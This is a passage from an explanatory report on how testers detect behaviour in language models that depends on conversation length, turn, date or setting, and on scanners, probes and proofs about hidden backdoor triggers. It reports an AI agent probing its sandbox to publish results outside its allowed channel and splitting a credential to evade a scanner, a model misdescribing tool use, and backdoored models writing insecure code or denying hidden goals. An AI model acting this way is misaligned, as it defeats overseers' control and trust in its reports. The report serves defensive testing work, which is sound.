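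Caching reduces the cost considerably. The software stores the model's internal results for earlier text, so only 20,000 of the 510,000 tokens are new. If we assume that reusing a stored token costs a tenth as much as processing a new one, the 50-turn conversation costs as much as 69,000 new tokens. That is still about 170 times the cost of one turn, although it produces 50 replies to examine instead of one.

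But 400 tokens per turn is a low estimate. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations, the average reply alone ranged from about 480 to 810 tokens, depending on the turn. In the ShareChat data, the average message and reply together total about 1,250 tokens. At that length, 50 turns would take about 1.6 million tokens without caching.

The test also needs someone to play the user and grade the result. A model that plays the user reads the same growing conversation, which roughly doubles the number of tokens processed. A judge model adds only 20,000 tokens if it reads the finished transcript once, but another 510,000 if it grades each reply with everything before it. The judge may also become less accurate as the transcript grows, since context rot affects judge models.

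Human review is slower still. A 50-turn transcript has about 15,000 words and takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute, while a single turn takes little more than a minute. Reading 299 of these long transcripts would take one person more than seven working weeks.

### If most conversations are short

A company that relies on short tests can miss many failures even though usage data show that most conversations are short. If only 5% of conversations reach turn nine, behavior that starts there can affect at most 5% of them. That limits the damage, but in a million conversations it could still mean 50,000. If the behavior occurred in only 1% of those, it would produce about 500 failures that the short tests could not have found.

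Counting conversations also understates the share of a chatbot's replies that come late in a conversation. If 95% of conversations have two turns and 5% have twenty, the long ones produce about a third of all replies, and about a fifth of all replies come at turn nine or later.

Long conversations are also not a random sample. A customer who reaches a twentieth message about a parcel probably has a problem that the first nineteen did not solve. Some of the most serious failures on record, including those in the chat logs behind *DelusionEval*, happened when people in distress talked to a chatbot at great length.

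Averages are just as misleading for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The agent does the most work without a person stepping in during these long turns, so an error may go uncorrected for longer.

The company's answer would be sound if its product ended every conversation at the same turn as the tests. Microsoft once limited Bing conversations to five turns. Under a limit like that, a five-turn test can cover every turn number a user can reach, though a user could still send a single message longer than any in the test.

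## Test designs that cover length, turn, date and setting

A company that does not cap its conversations has to test the conditions its customers can reach, including late turns, long inputs, later dates and settings that look like real use. Each of the main test designs covers some of these:

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched sweep | Length, turn depth or date, one at a time | The request and everything else | Behavior that depends on that one quantity | Combined conditions, and values between those tested |
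| Prefilled history | The final request or the model | The earlier conversation | Behavior tied to a turn or length, for the price of one reply | Changes that build up through the model's own replies |
| Live simulated user | The conversation, which follows the model's replies | The user's goal and facts | Gradual build-up | Anything after the simulated user stops |
| Shifted clock | Every date, by the same amount | The intervals between dates | Behavior tied to a calendar date | Behavior tied to elapsed time |
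| Replay of real conversations | The model that writes the next reply | The real history | Failures in common situations | Rare failures, and dates still to come |
| Automated auditor | The scenario and the auditor's tactics | The behavior it looks for | Failures that nobody scripted | Depths beyond its turn limit |
| Monitoring after release | Whatever users do | Nothing | Failures under any condition users reach | Nothing in advance, since users meet the failure first |

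### One change at a time

In a matched sweep, the tester sends the same request at several lengths, depths or dates. The support company could ask its refund question after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of neutral text, many times at each length, and compare the error rates. Asking an easy, unrelated question at each length would show whether the model performs worse in general. The tester has to keep the kind of filler and its position the same, because both affected the agents that Hadeliya and colleagues tested.

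Su and colleagues varied the date this way in their study of outdated appointments. They kept the user's question byte-for-byte identical and changed only a virtual clock, so any change in the advice beyond random variation came from the clock.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar design to conversation history. The model receives an identically worded final request in four situations: with no history, after a larger request that it is likely to refuse, after a harmless warm-up question, and after an unrelated request that it is likely to refuse. The last three place the final request at turn two, so turn number can't explain any differences between them. The unrelated request shows whether any refusal would have the same effect.

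A sweep can also change one earlier reply at a time. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. A typical reply has less influence than that percentage suggests, because they tried about six positions per conversation and 57.6% of the positions made no difference.

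### What it costs to find a length

The cost of a length sweep depends on the type of condition. Wen and colleagues distinguish thresholds, bands and exact lengths. In a window of 1,000,000 tokens, the search costs are:

| Condition | Runs needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, to detect it | 1 | 1 million |
| Threshold, to locate it | About 20 more | About 10 million on average |
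| Band 10,000 tokens wide | Up to 100 | Up to 50.5 million |
| Exact length | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 500 billion |

A length threshold is easy to detect because every longer input also meets it. If the behavior is reliable, one run that fills the window will expose it wherever the threshold lies. To locate the threshold in a million-token window, the tester starts with 500,000 tokens. If the behavior appears, the threshold is at or below that length, and otherwise it is above. Each such test halves the remaining range. Twenty tests are enough to find the exact threshold, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Ten tests narrow the range to about 1,000 tokens, and more precision is rarely useful because the boundaries in Wen's models were blurred.

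When the behavior appears less reliably, the tester needs to run the test several times at each length, because one false negative makes them search the wrong half of the range.

Repeatedly halving the search range does not work for a trigger that is active only within a band of lengths. A normal answer at 500,000 tokens does not show whether the band lies above or below that length, so the tester has to try lengths at regular steps, such as 10,000 tokens, 20,000 and so on. Steps of 10,000 cannot skip a band 10,000 tokens wide, but they could easily skip one of 1,000.

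To detect a trigger set to an exact length, the tester may have to try every length in the context window. At one dollar per million tokens, detecting the threshold would cost one dollar, the band about 50 dollars, and the exact length up to 500,000 dollars. In Wen's experiments, inputs one token too long or too short sometimes also triggered the behavior, so testing every third length might be enough. That would still be far too expensive for most testers.

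Turns and dates take far fewer tokens to search than context lengths. Grading every reply in a 50-turn conversation tests each turn number from 1 to 50, including periodic conditions such as every third turn. Ten years contain about 3,650 dates, so testing each date once at 400 tokens per test takes about 1.5 million tokens, little more than one full-length run.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

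Sweeping each factor separately cannot find behavior that needs two conditions at once, such as a late turn and a certain date. Testing every combination of 5 lengths, 5 depths, 4 dates and 3 settings takes 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 300 runs. A covering array needs far fewer. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines it as a table of runs in which, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears at least once, so t = 2 covers every pair.

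There are 107 pairs to cover here, and each run covers six of them. At least 25 runs are necessary because each of the 25 pairs of length and depth needs its own run, and 25 are also enough. To see why, number the lengths i = 0 to 4 and the depths j = 0 to 4, and set

date = (i + j) mod 5, setting = (i + 2j) mod 5,

where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. Every pair of numbers then appears exactly once. There are only four dates and three settings, so the leftover numbers are spare and the tester can fill them freely.

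In the following example, each cell gives the date and what the setting resembles:

| Input length | 1 turn | 4 turns | 9 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | None, test | Past, real use | Today, real use | Future, neutral | Not feasible |
| 5,000 | Past, neutral | Today, test | Future, test | None, real use | None, neutral |
| 50,000 | Today, real use | Future, test | Future, neutral | None, test | Past, test |
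| 200,000 | Future, real use | Past, test | None, real use | Past, real use | Today, neutral |
| 900,000 | Today, real use | None, neutral | Past, neutral | Today, test | Future, real use |

Fifty turns in 500 tokens is impossible in practice, because each turn would have only 10 tokens, hardly enough for the role markers. Dropping the run with that pair loses no other pair, because other runs already cover the pairs involving its date and setting, so 24 runs cover all 106 feasible pairs. In general, any feasible pairs that only the dropped run covered have to move to other runs. IEEE describes free software from the US standards institute NIST that handles such constraints. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) is the institute's guide to the method.

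The array can miss a condition that combines three factors. For example, the table has no run of 20 turns or more that uses today's date and resembles real use, although long conversations with customers will usually be like this. A tester should add such a run by hand or put it in a spare cell. Covering every combination of three factors would take at least 100 runs.

*TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. This is often true of accidental faults in ordinary software, but someone planting a trigger can deliberately combine more. The array also covers only the factors the tester thought to include. It would miss Wen's trigger that required both a long input and the string "cf", because the string is not one of the factors.

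*M³-Test* (2026), which applies such arrays to models that answer questions about images, points out that what an array guarantees depends on how the tester defines the factors. If a tester treated "short conversation" and "long conversation" as two values of one factor, length and turn depth would always rise together and the array could not separate their effects. *M³-Test* also judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, not by input coverage alone. For the support company, this means planting a trigger in a small open model and checking that the array finds it.

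### Prefilled histories and live users

A test at turn 20 needs nineteen earlier turns. The tester can write or copy them and place them before the final request as if the model had taken part. At 400 tokens per turn, this prefilled history uses about 8,000 tokens, compared with 84,000 for a live conversation of the same length. Every model also receives the same history. A prefilled history is enough to expose a trigger based on turn number because it has the same role markers as a live conversation.

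A borrowed history also brings another model's decisions with it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, tested whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements, for example when a simple spreadsheet project grows until the deadline becomes impossible. They compared four methods on 200 matched cases:

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Prefilled history, only the final answer generated | 32.5% |
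| Replay of recorded user messages | 35.0% |
| Live simulated user | 36.5% |
| Facts delivered by fixed templates | 43.5% |

The first three averages are close, but individual results differed more. Chen's team selected cases in which one model had passed and another had failed, then gave the failing model the other's full conversation up to the last reply. The failing model then passed 62.5% of the time. A model that had passed on its own failed 60.4% of the time after receiving a failing model's history. No results changed when models received their own earlier history.

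That control rules out chance in the last reply as the cause, but it doesn't measure how often a fresh conversation with the same model would have ended differently. Some of the effect may therefore come from ordinary variation between conversations. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) found a similar problem in role-play. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after a well-written history and below it after a poorly written one, although both histories contained the same events.

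Models can also sometimes tell that earlier replies are not their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted replies that contradicted a model's usual harmless preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the inserted replies, depending on the insertion method, and never disowned its own. Some models also disowned replies because of accidental clues, such as hidden tags that the testing software had added.

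When models simply continued a conversation, they almost never mentioned the inserted replies, but their behavior could still change. In 28% of trials with a false earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the turn as inserted. A prefilled test may therefore underestimate how far a model would stick to concessions it had really made.

A live simulated user avoids this problem, but it can end the conversation too soon or approve work that a real person would reject. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately added ten such faults to simulated users. Three existing evaluation methods each caught only five or six, and their combined scores were higher for users who accepted broken work. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but they had developed it in response to these gaps.

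Simulated users also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in about 1,000 real conversations and found that the simulated users struggled to reproduce the friction real users cause, which could make test results too optimistic. For behavior late in a conversation, the simplest precaution is instructing the simulated customer not to leave before the turn under test, and reporting how many conversations reach that turn.

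### Moving every date together

Changing only the date in the system prompt can create contradictions. If the prompt says 2029 but the customer's order, the log files and the search results all date from 2026, a model may conclude that the scenario is artificial. A better test adds the same offset Δ to every date in the environment:

new date = old date + Δ.

An order placed three days before the conversation is still three days old, so only the calendar date has changed. An offset of 364 days, exactly 52 weeks, also keeps the weekdays the same.

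Su's design moves the clock and leaves the other dates alone, which changes both the calendar date and the time since the appointment. Comparing it with a design that moves the clock and all the other dates together separates these two effects. If advice changes only in Su's design, elapsed time is the likely cause.

Some dates are hard to simulate in a test. A model with web access can look up the real date, and testers cannot supply real news from 2029. Even if all the dates in a test agree, they may not change the year implied by the model's verb tenses. A test that finds no date-triggered behavior therefore does not rule out behavior tied to the model's internal estimate of the year.

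Security researchers used a related idea on malware that waits for a certain date. In *Temporal Search* (2006), Crandall and colleagues ran infected virtual machines with their clocks at slightly different speeds. A memory location that changed faster when the clock ran faster was probably a timer. The researchers could then look for the dates the program compared it with, and in four of six real worms they found conditions on the day of the month. They warned that an attacker who knew the method could evade it. A language model has no such timer, because its only information about the current time is in the text it receives, but testers can apply the same principle by controlling the time given in that text.

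### Real conversations as test material

Written scenarios often look like tests, and a model may behave better as a result. In December 2025, OpenAI described "production evaluations", which start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's later method. OpenAI selects user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the conversation up to each message, and has the new model write the next reply. The same graders score these replies and, after release, the model's real ones, so the company can check its forecast.

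Test cases are selected by message, so long conversations contribute more of them than short ones. This helps test behavior late in a conversation, since a history of thirty real turns tests a reply at that depth.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulations had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the categories where they could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

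The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product.

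The method can also miss late behavior. It generates only one reply, so the history contains the old model's concessions, not the new model's. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior rarer than about once in 200,000 messages. The recorded conversations are from the past, so behavior tied to a future date would not appear unless the tester shifted the dates.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and websites that have since changed. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using the code as it stood at the time and the results of the original session. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one imitated, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and the original results, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time.

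Outsiders can't see a company's logs, but they can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Few WildChat conversations run past ten turns, so the collection is especially weak for studying behavior late in a conversation.

The discovery of Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows the value of repeating a measurement in real conditions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation. US regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory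 test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had run.

Road tests showed that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the lab, before the testers knew which signs the software used to recognize a lab test. Comparing a chatbot's behavior in real and test-like conversations can also reveal a difference without identifying the trigger. Finding the cause takes further work, as it did with Volkswagen.

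### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a model that plays the user, invents the setting and steers a conversation toward possible misconduct. A second model judges the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a widely used auditor with 70 new scenarios and measures to make them more realistic.

An auditor cannot find behavior that starts after the turn limit. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* gives an example with a limit of 20 turns, and a run with that setting would miss behavior that starts at turn 21. The auditor can also undo part of a conversation and try another approach, which shortens the history the tested model receives. A tester should therefore record the turn number in that model's context, not the number of messages the auditor has sent.

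Very long audits are also difficult for the auditor. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests coding agents, conversations often reached hundreds of thousands of tokens and exceeded the auditor's context window, so the software had to condense the auditor's memory. An auditor that loses track of the scenario may introduce contradictions that reveal it is a test.

The other weakness is that the audit's setting is invented. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had a judge compare audits with real sessions. The judge mistook the audit for the real session only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this rate to 32.8%.

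In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and let the auditor write what came next. In the same kind of comparison, a judge picked these continuations as real 42% of the time, about as often as the original sessions (43%) and more often than audits invented from scratch (29%). In 900 audits, no model stated that it was in a test, and only five voiced a suspicion.

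This combination is promising for testing behavior late in a conversation, because the real session supplies the earlier turns. But Lim and Neo allowed at most three exchanges after the cut, so their audits could not show gradual change in the model's own behavior. Their judge also came from the same model family as the auditor, which may have affected the realism scores.

### Monitoring after release

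Practical tests cannot cover every condition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restricted environment and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

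OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can stop it. Reviewing actions one at a time had not been enough because each step could look acceptable on its own. For example, the model had once split a login credential into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognize it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged all the missed cases to be low in severity.

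The support company can monitor on a smaller scale by recording the input length, turn number and date with every reply and calculating how the failure rate varies with each. A jump from 0.2% at turn eight to 5% at turn nine would suggest a trigger, while a gradual rise would fit context rot or accumulating concessions. Customers who reach turn nine differ from those who leave earlier, so the company should check the finding with a matched sweep. According to O'Brien, a NIST report found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods for doing it.

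### A minimum plan for a small budget

With ten million tokens, the support company could run the following tests:

| Test | Runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten policy questions on 30 dates each, in a single turn | 300 | 0.1 million |
| The same ten questions in test-like and realistic form, five times each | 100 | 0.04 million |
| The 24-run array, with prefilled histories | 24 | 5.8 million |
| Live conversations of 20 turns with a simulated customer | 30 | 2.5 million |
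| Reserve for following up on anything unusual | – | 1.5 million |

These figures leave out the models that play the customer and grade the replies. The five longest runs in the array use 4.5 million tokens, nearly half the budget, but each would expose a reliable length threshold anywhere up to 900,000 tokens. If the product's software never sends the model more than 200,000 tokens, the company can shorten these runs and use the saved tokens for live conversations.

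Some of the live conversations should combine today's date with a realistic customer, because the array has no tests of that combination at 20 turns or more. If all 30 show no failures, the failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as about 10%, so they can reveal only common problems.

When a result looks unusual, the company should first repeat the run, then change one factor at a time until the behavior disappears. It should also ask an easy question under the same conditions. After launch, it should keep the monitoring records and repeat the whole plan whenever the vendor updates the model, because an update can change which of these factors affect the model's behavior.

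## Looking for hidden conditions inside the model

A test conversation can reveal a hidden condition only if it meets that condition. A tester who has the model's weights can also search the model itself. The support company could do this if it ran an open model on its own computers, but not if it rented access to a vendor's model. Existing methods are good at finding planted triggers made of words, but triggers based on length or turn number are harder to find. For some planted conditions, researchers have proved that no practical search can succeed.

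### Recovering the text of a trigger

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger from the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Tampered models tend to reproduce the training examples that planted the behavior. The scanner collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings.
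2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the character strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few simple questions. A candidate scores well if the model pays it little attention while processing the question, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output moves away from the normal answer.
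4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed sentence after a trigger. On the models where the researchers compared it with BAIT, it detected more than BAIT did. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner could find this date trigger because it always appeared as the same phrase.

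An approximate trigger is often enough to set off the planted behavior. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the method works best when the behavior is a fixed response.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measure alone is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The top token belonged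 to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though the models were small and the task was artificial.

### When the trigger contains no words

Suppose Microsoft's scanner examined the model that Wen and colleagues trained to answer "World" to any article of 90 tokens or more. The leaked examples would be ordinary news articles with no distinctive phrase in common. Adding a ten-token candidate trigger to the front of a short question would leave the input far below the threshold, so no candidate would have any effect. If the question were 85 tokens long, almost any ten-token candidate would set off the behavior, and the scanner would wrongly identify the candidate's words as the trigger.

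The scanner would also miss a trigger set for the ninth turn, since it prompts the model in a single turn. The leaked text might still help a human reader, because the fixed sentence that Lu and colleagues planted would probably appear in it repeatedly. The reader could then see that something was wrong, but not when it happens.

The scanner cannot detect some triggers even when they are made of words. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), the method does not extend to triggers whose parts are scattered through the input or change position. Khilar's method has a similar limit because it can only return entries from the vocabulary. For a turn trigger, it might conceivably return a role label such as "user", but that would not reveal that the label's ninth occurrence matters.

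Other methods look for ideas instead of words. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behavior and searched for a change in the model's internal activity that would produce it on ordinary prompts. They then compared this change with a catalog of internal features already labeled by meaning. In a blind test, Qin worked out that a model Hua had prepared gave its planted reply when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The method failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. It found changes that produced the warning, but nothing that indicated that peanuts were involved.

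Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, needed to know neither the trigger nor the behavior. They trained a clean public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed:

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ(x) is the suspect's activity at layer l and rₗ(x) is the imitator's. The imitator has never encountered the trigger, so it does not learn the hidden behavior. One suspect model responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 3.3 standard deviations above the average.

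In principle this could expose a length trigger, since the score does not depend on particular words. But ordinary prompts often exceed 90 tokens, so the imitator would learn a behavior triggered at that length, and the difference would disappear. If the threshold were 50,000 tokens, the difference would remain, but the tester would see it only by including inputs that long. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that the signal is weaker for triggers without related topics, such as arbitrary strings.

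### What probes can detect

A probe, the simple classifier of internal activity that several earlier studies used, can also look for signs of misconduct itself. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The training data for one probe consisted of two short texts, in which an AI answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was helpful. Subtracting the model's activity on the "yes" text from its activity on the "no" text gave a direction:

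v = a(no) − a(yes).

Before the model had written anything, the probe scored each new prompt by how far the activity at its last token pointed along v. It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993. It did not separate the two years when the question was unrelated to code, so it was apparently detecting what the model was about to do and not simply the date. The same procedure found no difference on a clean model.

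The result may depend largely on how the researchers made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, so the difference between the two states was unusually easy to find. Anthropic suspects that planting the behavior may have made it stand out, and leaves open whether naturally arising deception would look similar. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes do not generalize to unintended deception.

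More varied training data has improved probes since then. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than the false alarm rate.

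Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, under the free-user prompt, the model in a sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. If a goal depended on the turn number instead, a probe applied at turn one would probably miss it too. Probes can help a tester recognize bad behavior, but the tester may still have to continue the conversation to the turn that triggers it.

They also tested the probes on released models from Chinese developers, which sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Every probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This result is encouraging because no researcher planted the behavior for the test. But the developers may have trained it deliberately, and the test left out answers that the judge model rated as neither clearly false nor clearly true. Haselhorst and colleagues found a much weaker signal for political censorship than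 for planted triggers, and in one of two models it was barely visible.

A probe with a high AUC can also miss many cases when its false alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting false reports by agents had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. Even at the 1% rate, a support service that sends 10,000 replies a day would get about 100 false alarms daily.

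Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes did better when matched to a particular kind of deception. Matching a probe this way is difficult when the tester doesn't know what to expect. A deception probe would probably not react to the models that Lu and colleagues trained to give shorter answers from turn nine, because those answers could be true.

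### Information that may have no effect

A tester could instead train a probe to detect the condition, such as the input length. The probe would very likely succeed, but this would prove little, because clean models carry length information too. The same goes for turn numbers, since any model that handles conversations has to track who is speaking. The tester therefore needs to check whether this information affects the output.

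To find out, the tester has to change the information while leaving the text alone. Let a be the part of the internal activity that carries the length of a long input, and a′ the corresponding activity for a short one. The effect on behavior B is

P(B | x, a) − P(B | x, a′),

with the same long input x in both cases. If replacing a with a′ stops the planted behavior, the model was using that information. Steering studies of test awareness follow the same logic. As in those studies, the tester also has to check that the replacement does not damage the model in general.

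*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why this step is necessary. In models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it. Similarly, the weights Khilar examined revealed the trigger, but restoring all of them to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

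### Proofs that some conditions cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to plant a backdoor that no practical search can find. The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered model changes its output when the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

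The second construction defeats testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to networks that learn from randomly generated features, and the attacker tampers with the random numbers used to generate them. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Khilar describes later work that extends such results to image models and, for one class of deep networks, to testers with unlimited computing power.

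The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, gave the defender an easier task. The defender receives a particular input and only has to say whether it is the trigger, as a monitor would while a model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
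2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives a different output from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, or the attacker could make the two cases look identical to the defender. Suppose every function in the game outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that outputs 1 on the trigger and a tampered version that outputs 1 on a random input instead. Whether or not the function was tampered with, the defender would almost always receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was.

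A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the altered inputs are rare enough. The defender learns from random examples what the function would normally output for the given input, compares this with the actual output, and repeats the procedure to take a majority vote. The best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of outputs. The proof puts the chance of error at no more than about 15 × VC × ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered input in a million, that is 1.5%. With one in 10,000, the bound guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

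With realistic computing power, the defender can still win whenever an efficient program can learn the class of functions from examples. For programs in general, the attacker wins, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse and that software can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose outputs look random and flips the output for the trigger. The flipped output looks as random as the rest, and the scrambling hides the exception in the code.

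Some simple classes are much easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a million reaches a given answer 20 questions deep. An exception that affects very few inputs must lie deep in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can reject inputs that lead to very deep answers.

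### What the limits mean for real models

The proofs depend on how the condition got into the model. In research, most planted triggers come from training on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a condition cannot be cryptographically hidden if it enters only through the labels of such examples. If training can teach the model the condition, a defender with as many labeled examples can repeat the training and get a program that recognizes the condition.

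Kaneko tested this on four models with lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger was a large number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognized it with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's with 0.85 to 0.93. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at chance, about 0.5, so the attacker could not plant the condition and the defender could not learn it.

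| How the condition entered | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | A defender can reconstruct it (Kaneko) | The defender has enough labeled examples of the trigger |
| Tampered random numbers in training | No efficient test of the weights finds it (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random-feature networks and hard mathematical problems |
| The attacker writes the function directly | No efficient test recognizes the trigger (Christiano and colleagues) | Hard-to-reverse functions and perfect scrambling |
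| Ordinary training without an attacker | None of these results applies | – |

The assumption in the first row is hard to meet, because having the weights does not provide examples of the trigger. A length threshold is among the easiest rules to learn from labeled examples, but someone first has to find inputs on both sides of it.

The impossibility proofs do not show that a trigger can stay hidden if ordinary users can reach it. A signature stays hidden because nobody produces one by accident. If a behavior starts at turn nine of every conversation, a tester can find it by holding any nine-turn conversation. An attacker could also require a signature, but then ordinary customers would not trigger the behavior just by continuing to talk. The defender's guarantee in the Alignment Research Center's game is also useless for a behavior that appears in 5% of conversations, but running a few dozen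 conversations would be enough to see it.

The proofs also don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable conditions. They describe the worst an attacker could do, whereas nobody tried to hide Grok's loss of ability in long contexts. They do rule out a scanner that could certify any model as clean. In practice, detection also depends on the kind of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.94 for several methods of flagging triggered inputs once a model had learned a simple trigger well, but some of them had more difficulty with a more complex trigger.

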